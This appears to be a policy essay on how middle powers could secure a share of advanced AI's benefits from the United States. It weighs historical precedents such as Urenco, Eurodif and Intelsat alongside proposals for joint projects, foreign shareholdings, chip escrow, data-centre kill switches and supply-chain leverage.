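The United States had offered to share ownership of atomic energy, a far more dangerous technology, in June 1946. Bernard Baruch, its representative at the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage every potentially dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after an adequate system of control was working.

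The Soviet Union proposed instead that countries first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out the controls. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Since the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

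Each side had a reasonable objection to going first. If the United States had destroyed its bombs, it could not have known whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some. If the Soviet Union had opened its mines and laboratories to the authority, it would have had to trust a country that still had the bomb and tested two in the Pacific that July. Even after disarmament, only the Americans would have known how to build bombs.

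The report on which Baruch based the plan partly addressed this by suggesting spreading the authority's plants among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, others would still have their own. This could have protected members once the system was running, but not during the dangerous years before then.

### Urenco and Eurodif

Two European companies that enrich uranium for reactors show how much the location of a plant can matter.

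Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to create Urenco, a uranium enrichment company. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of it, and two German energy companies own the rest. It has plants in all three countries, and a committee of the three governments must unanimously approve important decisions, such as transfers of its technology. If one government seized the plant in its country, the other two would still have theirs. The partnership has lasted more than half a century.

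Urenco is weaker evidence than it first appears that a leading country can be bound to share its technology, because Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had all been working on gas centrifuges and none was far ahead when they began. Sharing also contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor in the early 1970s, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme.

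Eurodif's only plant was in France. In 1975, Iran acquired an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif by taking 40% of a French-Iranian company that owned 25% of it. Iran also lent $1 billion towards building the plant and expected a tenth of the enriched uranium.

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled most of the country's nuclear programme and stopped its payments. When it later asked for uranium, France refused. The two countries disputed the loan bitterly for years, until France agreed in 1991 to a settlement of about $1.6 billion. Iran kept its shares but never received any uranium.

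France had some justification, since Iran had broken its own side of the contract first and few governments wanted to send it nuclear material. But an owner with a plant at home could have kept operating it during the dispute. Iran had paid for a plant that it could neither enter nor shut down, so France could finish and run it without Iranian help. Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

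### CERN and ITER

Scientific projects have been easier to share. Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Members pay according to their national income, but each has one vote. The founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. A member has little to lose if another country hosts the machines, because its scientists can work there and everyone can read the results.

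ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is closer to a technology that could one day make money. The European Union covers about 45% of the construction costs, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States cover about 9% each. They contribute mostly by making parts, so manufacturers in each country learn to build some of the reactor, and all members share the knowledge the project produces. Dividing the work this way is expensive and has contributed to long delays, but the host cannot take back the skills and knowledge that the other members gain.

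Russia's treatment since it invaded Ukraine in 2022 suggests that full membership offers some protection from exclusion. CERN, where Russia was only an observer, ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024. But Russia remains a member of ITER, which has no procedure for expelling a member and needed the parts Russia was making.

### What decided whether owners got their share

| Project | Where the plant was | Who ran it | Who still needed the partners | What the partners got |
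|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | In orbit, with ground stations in members' own countries | COMSAT, then Intelsat's staff | The United States, until there were other satellites and cables | Service, a return on capital, and shares in 2001 |
| Urenco | In all three founding countries | A jointly owned company | Each of the three governments | Profits and enrichment plants at home |
| Eurodif (Iran's stake) | France | A French-led company | Nobody, once the plant existed | Repayment of the loan, but no uranium |
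| CERN | The French-Swiss border | International staff | The laboratory, for yearly contributions | Results and access for their scientists |
| ITER | France | International staff | The project, for parts | Knowledge and work for their factories, but no electricity |

Co-owners of a technology are safest with a plant on their own soil, but Intelsat's members did well without one. An American company controlled the satellites for years, and the headquarters were in Washington. The satellites earned little without the other members' ground stations, which protected those members. Who ran the system mattered less than whether the operator could run it profitably without the other owners.

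Iran's money was useful to Eurodif only until the plant was finished, whereas Intelsat needed its members' ground stations every day. AI development depends on both kinds of partner. Forethought points out that the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because it needs chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. That should help those countries get good terms in any project modelled on Intelsat. But chips keep working after delivery. Once the United States had enough of them, or could make its own, its partners would be closer to Iran's position than to that of Intelsat's members.

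## Proposals for international ownership of advanced AI

Intelsat's members paid for their shares before its satellites had earned anything, so they already had a claim on the revenue when it arrived. Several proposals would give countries a similar claim on advanced AI, either through a single project that governments own jointly or through shares in today's leading AI companies.

### Why a share may bind better than a pledge

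An owner's claim, unlike a pledge, does not depend on a new decision to pay each year. If Canada holds 2% of an American developer's shares, it gets its part of any dividend automatically, because a company cannot pay some holders of a class of shares and not others. To take the shares away, the American government would need a law or an order, and American shareholders might oppose it for fear that their own shares could be taken next.

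Canada could also sell its shares if it expected trouble, whereas it would find no buyer for a vague promise to share the gains. But it would have to sell before other investors expected the same trouble.

International ownership has two limits. Owning a share doesn't guarantee access to what is produced. Iran owned part of Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company, but never received any uranium because France controlled the plant. Most shares also have to be bought, which favors countries that are already rich.

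### One project that governments own together

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an especially strict version. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and would do so in a single, highly secure facility, perhaps in Singapore. Its members would ban all other training runs above a set size. The paper suggested a limit of 10²⁴ computing operations, which the largest models of 2023 had already passed.

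Members would share the benefits "equitably", beginning with scientific discoveries, which cost almost nothing to share with another country. The paper does not give a formula for dividing profits, and it sets aside the question of political feasibility.

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), William MacAskill proposes a project modelled on Intelsat and gives specific figures for it. He calls the details "almost certainly off-base", but offers them so that others have something concrete to criticise. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people.

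| Owner | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany | 15% in total | Yes |
| Countries "in good standing" | 10%, half split equally and half by population | None mentioned for non-members |
| Later members, including companies | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

The eight smaller founders would average just under 2%. Taiwan would not be a founder, because MacAskill wants to make it easier for China to take part, but it could join later.

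The United States could win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions would include when to deploy a model, what values to give it and whether to release its weights. They would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so at least five of the other eight founders would have to agree with the United States.

The rule about founders is essential, but the draft treaty at the end of the note omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. Companies' shares carry no votes, so if companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make every major decision alone.

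The list of major decisions does not include how much profit to pay out. The project's rules would therefore allow the United States to vote each year to reinvest all the profit, leaving the other owners with nothing.

Members would agree not to train models above 10²⁷ operations outside the project without its approval. The note also proposes physical safeguards in case the United States tried to take over once the AI was built. Half the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them.

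A non-member country that trained no frontier models of its own and attacked no member would be in good standing. It could buy access to the project's models and trade in AI products, and it would receive part of the 10%. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. A non-member not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

If about 190 countries qualified, Kenya would own roughly 0.06% of the project. If the project then paid out $1 trillion in profits, Kenya would receive about $600 million, or $11 for each of its roughly 57 million people. That is a small sum, but Kenya would not have to buy the shares.

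The treaty would be temporary, like Intelsat's first agreement, with permanent terms due within five years of the AI's arrival or in 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat is a poor precedent for settling the terms later, because the United States still needed other countries' ground stations when it accepted a smaller share in 1971. Five years after building AI that can do nearly every job, it might need much less from other countries.

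MacAskill expects the United States to join to share costs, recruit foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Other countries could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or close their markets if it refused. MacAskill adds that these threats might not have to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little by joining. This small concession makes the plan more feasible, but a middle power might think the plan too weak because of it.

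### Shares in existing companies

Nick Bostrom would rather build on what already exists. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes a model in which one or more private companies develop AGI and sell shares to investors worldwide. Foreign governments, including those of America's rivals, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Some shares might carry 1,000 votes and others only one, and the company could reserve the high-vote shares for countries that accept common rules on responsible AI.

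Bostrom prefers developing AI through companies with international shareholders to a joint state project, because companies can start at once and raise private money, while a treaty could take years to negotiate. He also argues that today's developers would resist this approach less than a plan to replace them.

A share in a company might be legally safer than a share in a treaty organisation. Congress can override a treaty as easily as it overrode the Quebec Agreement with the McMahon Act, and the other parties then have no remedy in American courts. But the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property it takes.

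Bostrom also suggests ways to make seizure harder:

- American leaders could repeatedly promise not to nationalise the company or tax it punitively, preferably in laws and treaties.
- The company could keep some of its intellectual property and equipment abroad, as oil and mining firms do in unstable countries.
- Data centres could run only while enough foreign governments kept sending them coded approvals, so that several governments together could stop the machines but no single one could.
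- Wealthy and influential Americans could own shares, which would give them a personal reason to oppose confiscation.

The last idea works best against a measure that hurts all shareholders. It would do little against a tax that fell only on foreigners, and American shareholders might even welcome such a tax if it spared them from paying one.

Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence. Two per cent of a company worth $1.8 trillion costs $36 billion, about a quarter of Kenya's annual GDP. But he argues that the likely alternatives are worse. He estimates that world share ownership has a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means that everyone owns the same amount and 1 means that one person owns everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96.

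One reader objected that the plan would legitimise a vast windfall for founders and early investors. Bostrom replied that governments could tax the largest gains more heavily, as long as the rate did not approach 100%. But the host government would collect most of that tax, so a tax meant to reduce unfairness among Americans could leave foreigners with less.

### What governments own today

Some governments are already following Bostrom's advice. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic and owned about 1% of it in October (The Business Times, *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC*, 2026). The following month, Anthropic raised $81 billion in an initial public offering that valued the company at $1.5 trillion (The Business Times, *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion*, 2026), making a 1% stake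 worth $15 billion.

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, has stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Its gain on Anthropic alone was about $20 billion at the end of the first day's trading, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in October OpenAI was seeking another $30 billion from investors including Emirati funds. Qatar's sovereign fund has also invested in Anthropic more than once. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the average listed company in the world, so it owns part of Google, Microsoft and Amazon without betting specifically on AI.

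These investments show that a foreign state can get a real claim on a leading developer if it has cash that the developer wants. Most middle powers do not have a large pool of savings to invest. Britain, for example, would have to borrow, and its taxpayers would bear the loss if the shares fell.

### What a 2% stake would bring

A 2% stake in Anthropic would cost Canada about $36 billion at the company's value after its first day of trading, which CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) puts at just under $1.8 trillion. Anthropic does not plan to pay dividends soon, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (2026), so at first Canada would gain only if the share price rose.

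Now suppose the company earns $1 trillion a year before tax, pays federal tax at 21%, and pays half of the remainder to its shareholders. Canada would get $7.9 billion a year, or about $190 per Canadian. The table shows what could happen to that income, with each change added to the ones above it.

| Change | Canada's stake | Canada's yearly dividend |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $7.9 billion |
| The company gives an American public fund as many new shares as already exist | 1% | Just under $4 billion |
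| Congress raises the tax on the company's profits to 60% | 1% | $2 billion |
| Congress taxes dividends paid to foreign governments at 30% | 1% | $1.4 billion |

Canada would lose more than four-fifths of its income and still own every share it had bought.

Dilution hurts existing owners when a company gives new shares away or sells them for less than a fair price. If a company worth $1.8 trillion sold $200 billion of new shares at a fair price, Canada's 2% stake would fall to 1.8% but would still be worth $36 billion. A court might stop a forced gift of shares to a public fund.

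Courts would be much less likely to stop a tax. Foreign governments pay no American tax on most dividends, but only because Congress exempted them. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have ended the exemption for countries whose taxes it considered unfair to American companies. Congress dropped the clause after the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from parts of a global minimum tax. So the United States has already used the tax treatment of foreign investors as a bargaining tool against its allies.

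Bostrom accepts that an Intelsat-style project might do better here, because its members could receive their profits free of American tax.

A US president who declares an emergency can freeze a foreign state's assets. In 2021, after the Taliban took power, the United States froze about $7 billion belonging to Afghanistan's central bank. A US government committee can also force a foreign investor to sell on security grounds, and in 2023 it reportedly made a Saudi-backed fund sell its stake in an American AI chip start-up.

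The US government can reduce the value of a foreign stake in an AI company without touching the shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors US government actions could reduce its revenue. American shareholders would lose money too, which gives foreign owners some protection.

The American government could take an AI company and pay its owners. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) gives the example of a company with 100 million shares trading at $2 each. The government can take control of it for $200 million, though the owners may go to court to argue for more. Porcaro thinks the government might get Anthropic at a steep discount.

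Even full compensation would give Canada only what its shares were worth on the day of the takeover. If the government took the company at $1.8 trillion and it would have been worth $18 trillion five years later, Canada would receive $36 billion and miss a further $324 billion in gains. The market price includes investors' guesses about future profits, so this is fair if everyone has the same information. It would be unfair if officials had seen a powerful new model that investors knew nothing about.

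### What the law protects

Bostrom says the Fifth Amendment also protects foreign states that own American shares. The law is clearer for private foreign investors. In 1931 the Supreme Court ruled that a Russian shipping company was entitled to compensation for ship contracts that the American government took over during the First World War. But in 2002 a federal appeals court held that foreign states are not "persons" under the amendment's guarantee of due process. A government might therefore be safer investing through a company or a pension fund.

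South Korea and Singapore have a second route, because their trade agreements let their investors take the United States to international arbitration. Britain and Japan have no such agreement, and Canada gave up this right when a new trade agreement replaced NAFTA in 2020. But under the Korean agreement, arbitrators must accept a government's claim that it acted for essential security, and a government taking over an AI company would almost certainly make that claim.

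Courts can also be slow. The United States guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux by treaty, then seized them in the 1870s after gold was found there. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land. Money would likewise be a poor substitute for a country that needed access to AI.

### Votes and dividends

Owning shares in an AI company does not necessarily give a country any say in how it is run. After Anthropic's share sale, its founders were due to control 50.1% of the votes through a single company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Amazon and Google were together due to own more than 28% of Anthropic, in shares that generally carry no votes. A foreign government with 2% could hardly expect more influence than Amazon or Google.

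American rules also encourage foreign governments to buy small, passive stakes. These usually escape a security review, but a stake that comes with a board seat or access to technical secrets may not. The easiest option for a middle power is therefore to buy a share of the profits without any control over the company. That may be enough for a country that mainly wants income, but it does not help one that fears losing access to the models, because owning shares does not give it a right to buy that access.

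MacAskill's project would give other countries up to 48% of the votes, but the United States would have the majority and half the data centres. The other countries' votes would limit only some of what it could do. If it wanted the project to deploy a model that most other founders opposed, they could block the deployment as long as the United States followed the rules. If it wanted to keep the profits for itself, it could vote to reinvest them. If it sent soldiers into the data centres on its own territory, the other countries could not stop it by voting, even if they held 52% of the votes.

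The votes could still make this kind of seizure harder, because the United States would have to break a clear rule in public. That would make it easier for the other founders to act together and for American engineers to refuse to help.

But the United States would be strongly tempted to stop sharing. If the project earned $1 trillion a year, the other owners' 48% would be worth $480 billion a year. In the earlier model of promise-keeping, with *d* at 0.95, the United States would keep sharing only if a breach cost it at least $505 billion a year. Canada's private 2% stake would bring in only $7.9 billion, so small foreign stakes, mixed in with those of millions of Americans, may be safer.

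### A project without the United States

Middle powers would not have to rely on an American promise if they could build frontier AI themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), published by the University of Oxford's AI governance group, argues that this is feasible for a partnership of such countries. The members would share costs, researchers and data, and each would have guaranteed access to the models.

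The participating countries would still have to trust one another, since a few countries would host the main facilities. But none of them would be far ahead of the rest, just as none of the countries that founded Urenco was far ahead of the others.

The blueprint estimates the cost by extending past trends:

| | 2025 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| The most expensive training run | $0.5 billion | $6.6 billion |
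| The most expensive computing cluster | $3 billion | $20.6 billion |

The European Union alone had committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, so on these figures a partnership could afford to compete. Abecassis and colleagues add that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But many of them live in the United States and would have to be persuaded to leave.

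The estimate already looks too low, because it covers a single training run or cluster, whereas a leading developer pays for many. The blueprint also cites forecasts several times higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, but also calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. That suggests a developer can reach the frontier on fairly little of investors' money if customers pay for the rest, though a new government project would have no customers at first.

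Tom Davidson recommends that middle powers concentrate on securing access to American models rather than develop their own, because catching up would be very hard. Anton Leicht used to share that scepticism but has become less sure. *The Moonshot*, an essay by Leicht, describes a joint project that governments would have to pay for because their countries' capital markets are too small. Leicht has put the cost at about $500 billion, and says that readers can take the essay as a plan or as proof that the idea would never work.

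A project that stayed a year behind the frontier might still be worth having. Its members could refuse a bad American offer without losing access to advanced AI altogether, so they would get better terms. Abecassis and colleagues also expect the project to bring researchers home and improve public services even if it never caught up.

The United States would still have influence over the project. According to the blueprint, the other G7 countries have the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. To close that gap, the partners would have to buy mostly American chips, and they would need the US government's permission to import them.

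## Chips, data centres and supply chains as security for a promise

Middle powers need American permission to buy the best AI chips, but the United States also depends on other countries for its hardware. Most of its advanced chips come from Taiwan, much of their memory comes from South Korea, and American companies run some of their data centres abroad. Other countries could use this hardware as security for a promise to share, the way a bank holds a house as security for a loan.

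### Hostages in contracts

Rulers once guaranteed treaties by handing over hostages, often their own children. Economists use "hostage" for any asset that one side of a deal loses if it cheats. In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) argued that hostages help companies trade when one of them has to make a specialised investment that it cannot undo. For example, a supplier might build a factory that is useful to only one customer. The supplier has less to fear if the customer has also put money into the factory and would lose it by cancelling the order.

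A hostage works only if its holder would keep or destroy it after a breach and otherwise leave it alone. A holder that wants the asset for itself may be tempted to invent a breach, so the safest hostage is worth a lot to the promiser and little to anyone else. AI chips, however, are valuable to almost everyone. A partial remedy would be to let the holder switch the chips off but not use them. The recipient would then get no compensation for a broken promise, but the promiser would still lose the use of the chips.

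### Putting chips in escrow

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place many AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and keep using them remotely to train and run models. If the United States broke its commitment, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. They had in mind a commitment not to attack other countries, but the same arrangement could back a promise to share AI's gains.

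The earlier model of promise-keeping shows how large the escrow would have to be. There *s* is the yearly cost of sharing, *L* the yearly loss from stopping and *d* the weight of next year relative to this one. A promiser that also forfeits an asset worth *H* as soon as it stops keeps its word if

*H* ≥ (*s* − *d* × *L*) / (1 − *d*)

Suppose the promiser has pulled far ahead, so that *s* is $100 billion, *L* is only $50 billion and *d* is 0.95. Over all future years, stopping would save it $2 trillion and cost it $950 billion. The escrow has to cover the difference, $1.05 trillion.

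A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so the $1.05 trillion escrow would pay for about 28 of them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the biggest American technology companies' 2026 spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion, so the escrow would equal about 19 months of spending at that rate.

It would also be several times larger than all the AI computing capacity now outside the United States. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as the chips inside it, which suggests a world total of about 20 gigawatts. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would cost $760 billion to build.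 About 28% of AI compute is outside the United States, and that share would cost roughly $210 billion, or $140 billion without China.

These figures are rough because they price old chips as new and include foreign companies' hardware, which the United States would not much mind losing. But the total has grown since January. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put worldwide demand at "tens of gigawatts" by July. At 40 gigawatts, the foreign part, including China, would be worth about $430 billion, still less than half of what the escrow needs.

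A smaller escrow would support a smaller promise. With *d* at 0.95, each dollar in escrow adds only five cents a year to the largest credible promise, so an escrow of $140 billion would raise it from $47.5 billion a year to $54.5 billion.

But chips could be worth more to the promiser than they cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt American data centre is worth about $10 billion to its owner over its life, or $100 billion per gigawatt. A promiser that could replace the chips at once would lose only the $38 billion they cost. If it had to wait years for replacements, it might lose most of the $100 billion, and 10 or 11 gigawatts would be enough security. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says that chip production has become a binding constraint and that new factories take years to build, so the loss may currently be closer to the higher figure.

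Unlike reputation, escrow also works on an impatient government. If *d* falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the escrow needed falls from $1.05 trillion to $550 billion, because a government that breaks its promise loses the asset immediately but gains most of its savings later.

Companies own the data centres, which complicates their use as security. If Washington broke its promise and the host country seized a Microsoft site, Microsoft would bear the loss. The company would lobby hard against a breach, but a president might care less about the loss than Microsoft would.

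### Three difficulties with escrow

**When to return the chips.** If the host had to return the chips on a fixed date, the United States could break its promise the day after. Patell and Guest mainly propose leaving the chips abroad indefinitely, which the United States might accept because it could keep using them. Their alternative is to return the chips a set time after AI reaches an agreed level of capability. That would give a rival a few years to catch up or negotiate, but would not help a country that expects payments for decades.

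**How much to hold.** The escrow would have to grow with the promiser's wealth. If the promise were for a percentage of income and tenfold growth raised *s* to $1 trillion while *L* stayed at $50 billion, the escrow would need to be about $19 trillion. Chips also lose importance quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the leader's total grew at that rate, chips that made up 20% of it would make up 1.3% three years later.

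Patell and Guest suggest adding to the escrow as the economy grows, or filling it with things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. But a duty to add to the escrow is itself a promise, and it would come due just as the promiser was becoming harder to punish.

An aggressive United States might take the chips back by force. The host could destroy them at the first sign of a breach, so the attacker would have to strike the host and its main target at the same time. A broken promise to share is unlikely to start a war, but a small host might give in to tariffs or a threat to cut off its access to AI. Spreading the chips among several countries would make such coercion harder.

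The host could also lose the chips through no fault of either side. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues note.

A host might suspend a data centre if a payment was a month late or 5% short, but no host would destroy $1 trillion of hardware over it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt site running at full capacity earns nearly $200 million a month, so a host could suspend one site for a month over a small breach and several for longer over a large one.

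Countries that host American data centres for commercial reasons already have some of this power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a bloc of such hosts to OPEC, the group of oil exporters. They think the bloc could do real harm with even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing power, if it could credibly take that share offline.

A formal escrow is much further away. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to one today, and they are not convinced that it should.

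### Kill switches on American data centres

Tom Davidson of Forethought proposes using data centres inside the United States as the security. Under a deal he calls "chips for frontier access", allies would keep supplying the United States with chips in return for access to frontier AI. The allies would worry that the United States might end the deal once superintelligence had made it strong enough to manage without them, so they would hold kill switches that could destroy American data centres if it withdrew access.

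Davidson credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and expects governments to consider it only once they fully understand the stakes. A related idea is to put the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space.

Kill switches would largely solve the problem of how much security to hold, because the security would grow with the promiser's wealth. On the estimate above, American data centres would have cost about $550 billion to build at the start of 2026. If AI came to run most of the American economy, losing them would cost far more. Kill switches also wouldn't require anyone to move chips abroad.

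But it's hard to believe that an ally would use the switch. If Japan destroyed American data centres, it would cut off Japanese companies that relied on them and could expect severe retaliation from a much stronger country. A switch that slowed the data centres or turned them off for a week would be easier to use, so the threat to use it would be more believable.

False shutdowns are a serious danger. Suppose eight allies each have a switch that can trigger a shutdown alone, and each switch has a 1% chance a year of going off because of a fault, a hacker or a rogue official. The chance of at least one false shutdown within ten years is 55%. If a shutdown required three allies to act together and their errors were independent, the chance would fall to about 1 in 2,000. However, one cyberattack might compromise several switches at once. A country cut off by the United States would also have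 to persuade two others to act, and they might refuse in order to protect their own access.

Automatic switches would remove doubts about whether an ally would dare to act. Patell and Guest describe one that would cut power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. They compare it to the "snapback" clause in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in 2025. The sanctions returned without a vote in favour, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

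An automatic switch needs a clear signal, and a broken promise to share may not provide one. A computer could detect that a model had stopped answering Canadian users, but it could not easily determine whether the developer had withdrawn access, had a technical fault or was responding to a real safety problem. Patell and Guest see a dilemma over whether to include an override, since it might let a dominant state escape the penalty, but a false alarm could be disastrous without it.

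Washington has good reasons to refuse. Foreign officials would be able to disable systems that American hospitals, banks and armed forces use, a power the United States works hard to deny China. China could also try to reach those systems by hacking an ally. In 2024 American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, had broken into critical infrastructure in the United States. Patell and Guest remark that such intrusions may already amount to a crude kill switch.

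Even if the United States agreed, it could build new data centres without switches or use its AI to disable the existing switches. The allies would need inspectors to find secret sites, and the switches would have to withstand a much more capable opponent than anyone faces today.

### Leverage from the supply chain

Davidson's deal depends on the allies having something to withhold. The table shows who makes the hardest parts to replace.

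| Input | Leading makers | American position |
|---|---|---|
| The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon with light | ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker | Supplies essential parts, including light sources |
| Other advanced chipmaking equipment | Companies in Japan, the United States and the Netherlands | Strong |
| Advanced AI chips | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | Designs most of them and hosts TSMC factories in Arizona |
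| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips quickly | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | One of the three makers |

Memory rose from 52% of the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024 to 63% in 2026, according to Epoch AI. This gives more leverage to the countries that supply it, especially South Korea.

If the allies stopped deliveries, the chips already in American data centres would keep working. But the lack of new chips would soon matter to the United States, because the stock of AI compute is growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025.

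Replacing the suppliers would take years at today's speed. TSMC started building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production in late 2024, even though it already knew how to make the chips and could import the machines. China has had a much harder time. It has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014, yet in 2025 it probably made only 1–4% as many AI chips as the United States, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

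The United States would do better than China, since it has Micron, several leading equipment makers and a growing number of domestic factories. TSMC said in 2025 that it would raise its investment in Arizona to $165 billion. Each new factory there slightly reduces American dependence on Taiwan.

Two recent disputes show what a supplier can achieve. In April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of several rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, and car factories in several countries soon ran short. China announced wider controls that October. Within weeks the United States agreed to lower some tariffs and suspend a new export-control rule for a year, and China suspended the wider controls. China had a near-monopoly and was willing to accept the losses that came with using it.

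Japan got much less from restricting exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019. Korean companies kept their factories running, found other suppliers and started making more of the chemicals at home. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, after some of its companies had lost business for good.

The allies in the AI supply chain are in a weaker position than China was. Taiwan has the most to withhold, but it relies on the United States for weapons and perhaps for its survival, so it could hardly threaten an embargo. The Netherlands would have to take into account American control over parts of ASML's machines. Canada and the UK make none of the items in the table, so they would need the countries that do to bargain on their behalf too.

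Davidson answers that the allies need a credible alternative, which could only be China. They would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China if the United States refused them access to its best AI. Davidson admits that this is far outside what governments would consider today. It would also be risky, because the allies would be helping China take the lead and would then depend on a Chinese promise.

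### How AI could end that leverage

Supply-chain leverage lasts only until the leader can replace its suppliers. Suppose *d* is 0.95 and breaking a promise again saves $100 billion a year, or $2 trillion over all future years. The allies respond by cutting off supplies, which costs the leader $300 billion a year from the following year until it has built replacements. The total cost depends heavily on how long it takes to build them.

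| Years of losses before the leader replaces its suppliers | Total cost of the cut-off | Does the leader keep its promise? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.29 trillion | Yes |
| 4 | $1.06 trillion | No |
| 1 | $285 billion | No |

The suppliers alone could make the promise credible only if replacing them took about nine years. If it took four years, an escrow could make up the difference, but it would need to hold about $940 billion.

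AI could greatly shorten the replacement time. It might work out manufacturing methods that took TSMC and ASML decades to develop, and robots might build the factories faster. Some steps would still take time, such as testing a new machine or learning to make chips with few defects, so nobody knows how far the delay would shrink. The leader could also stockpile chips before breaking its promise.

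Better software would also help the leader hold out against a chip embargo. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, reports that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years without new chips, the leader could train such a model with an eighth of the compute. It would still fall behind a rival with the same software and more chips, so the threat of an embargo is strongest while the race with China is close.

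A supplier would therefore do better to trade its leverage for something lasting, such as shares or chips on its own soil, than to save the threat of an embargo for the 2030s.

### When the exporter holds the switch

Chips on a country's soil are worth less to it if the exporter can monitor or limit them remotely. American officials have a legitimate reason to want such controls, because smugglers divert chips to China. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

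A server at a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply, which only that chip could have signed. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal can travel faster than light. Using several servers can narrow down the area. The check reveals roughly where the chip is but does not stop it from working.

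A remote limit is much more intrusive. A chip might need a new code from the exporter every 90 days and slow down or stop without it. A country that owned 100,000 such chips could lose the use of all of them within three months. The exporter could revoke access to them almost as easily as to an online subscription, even though the chips were in the country's own building.

By 2026, location checks were much closer to general use than remote limits were. Bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would require them on exported AI chips, and the Trump administration's AI plan that year recommended exploring them. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed location software that customers could choose to install. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that chips able to enforce more detailed rules might take several more years to develop.

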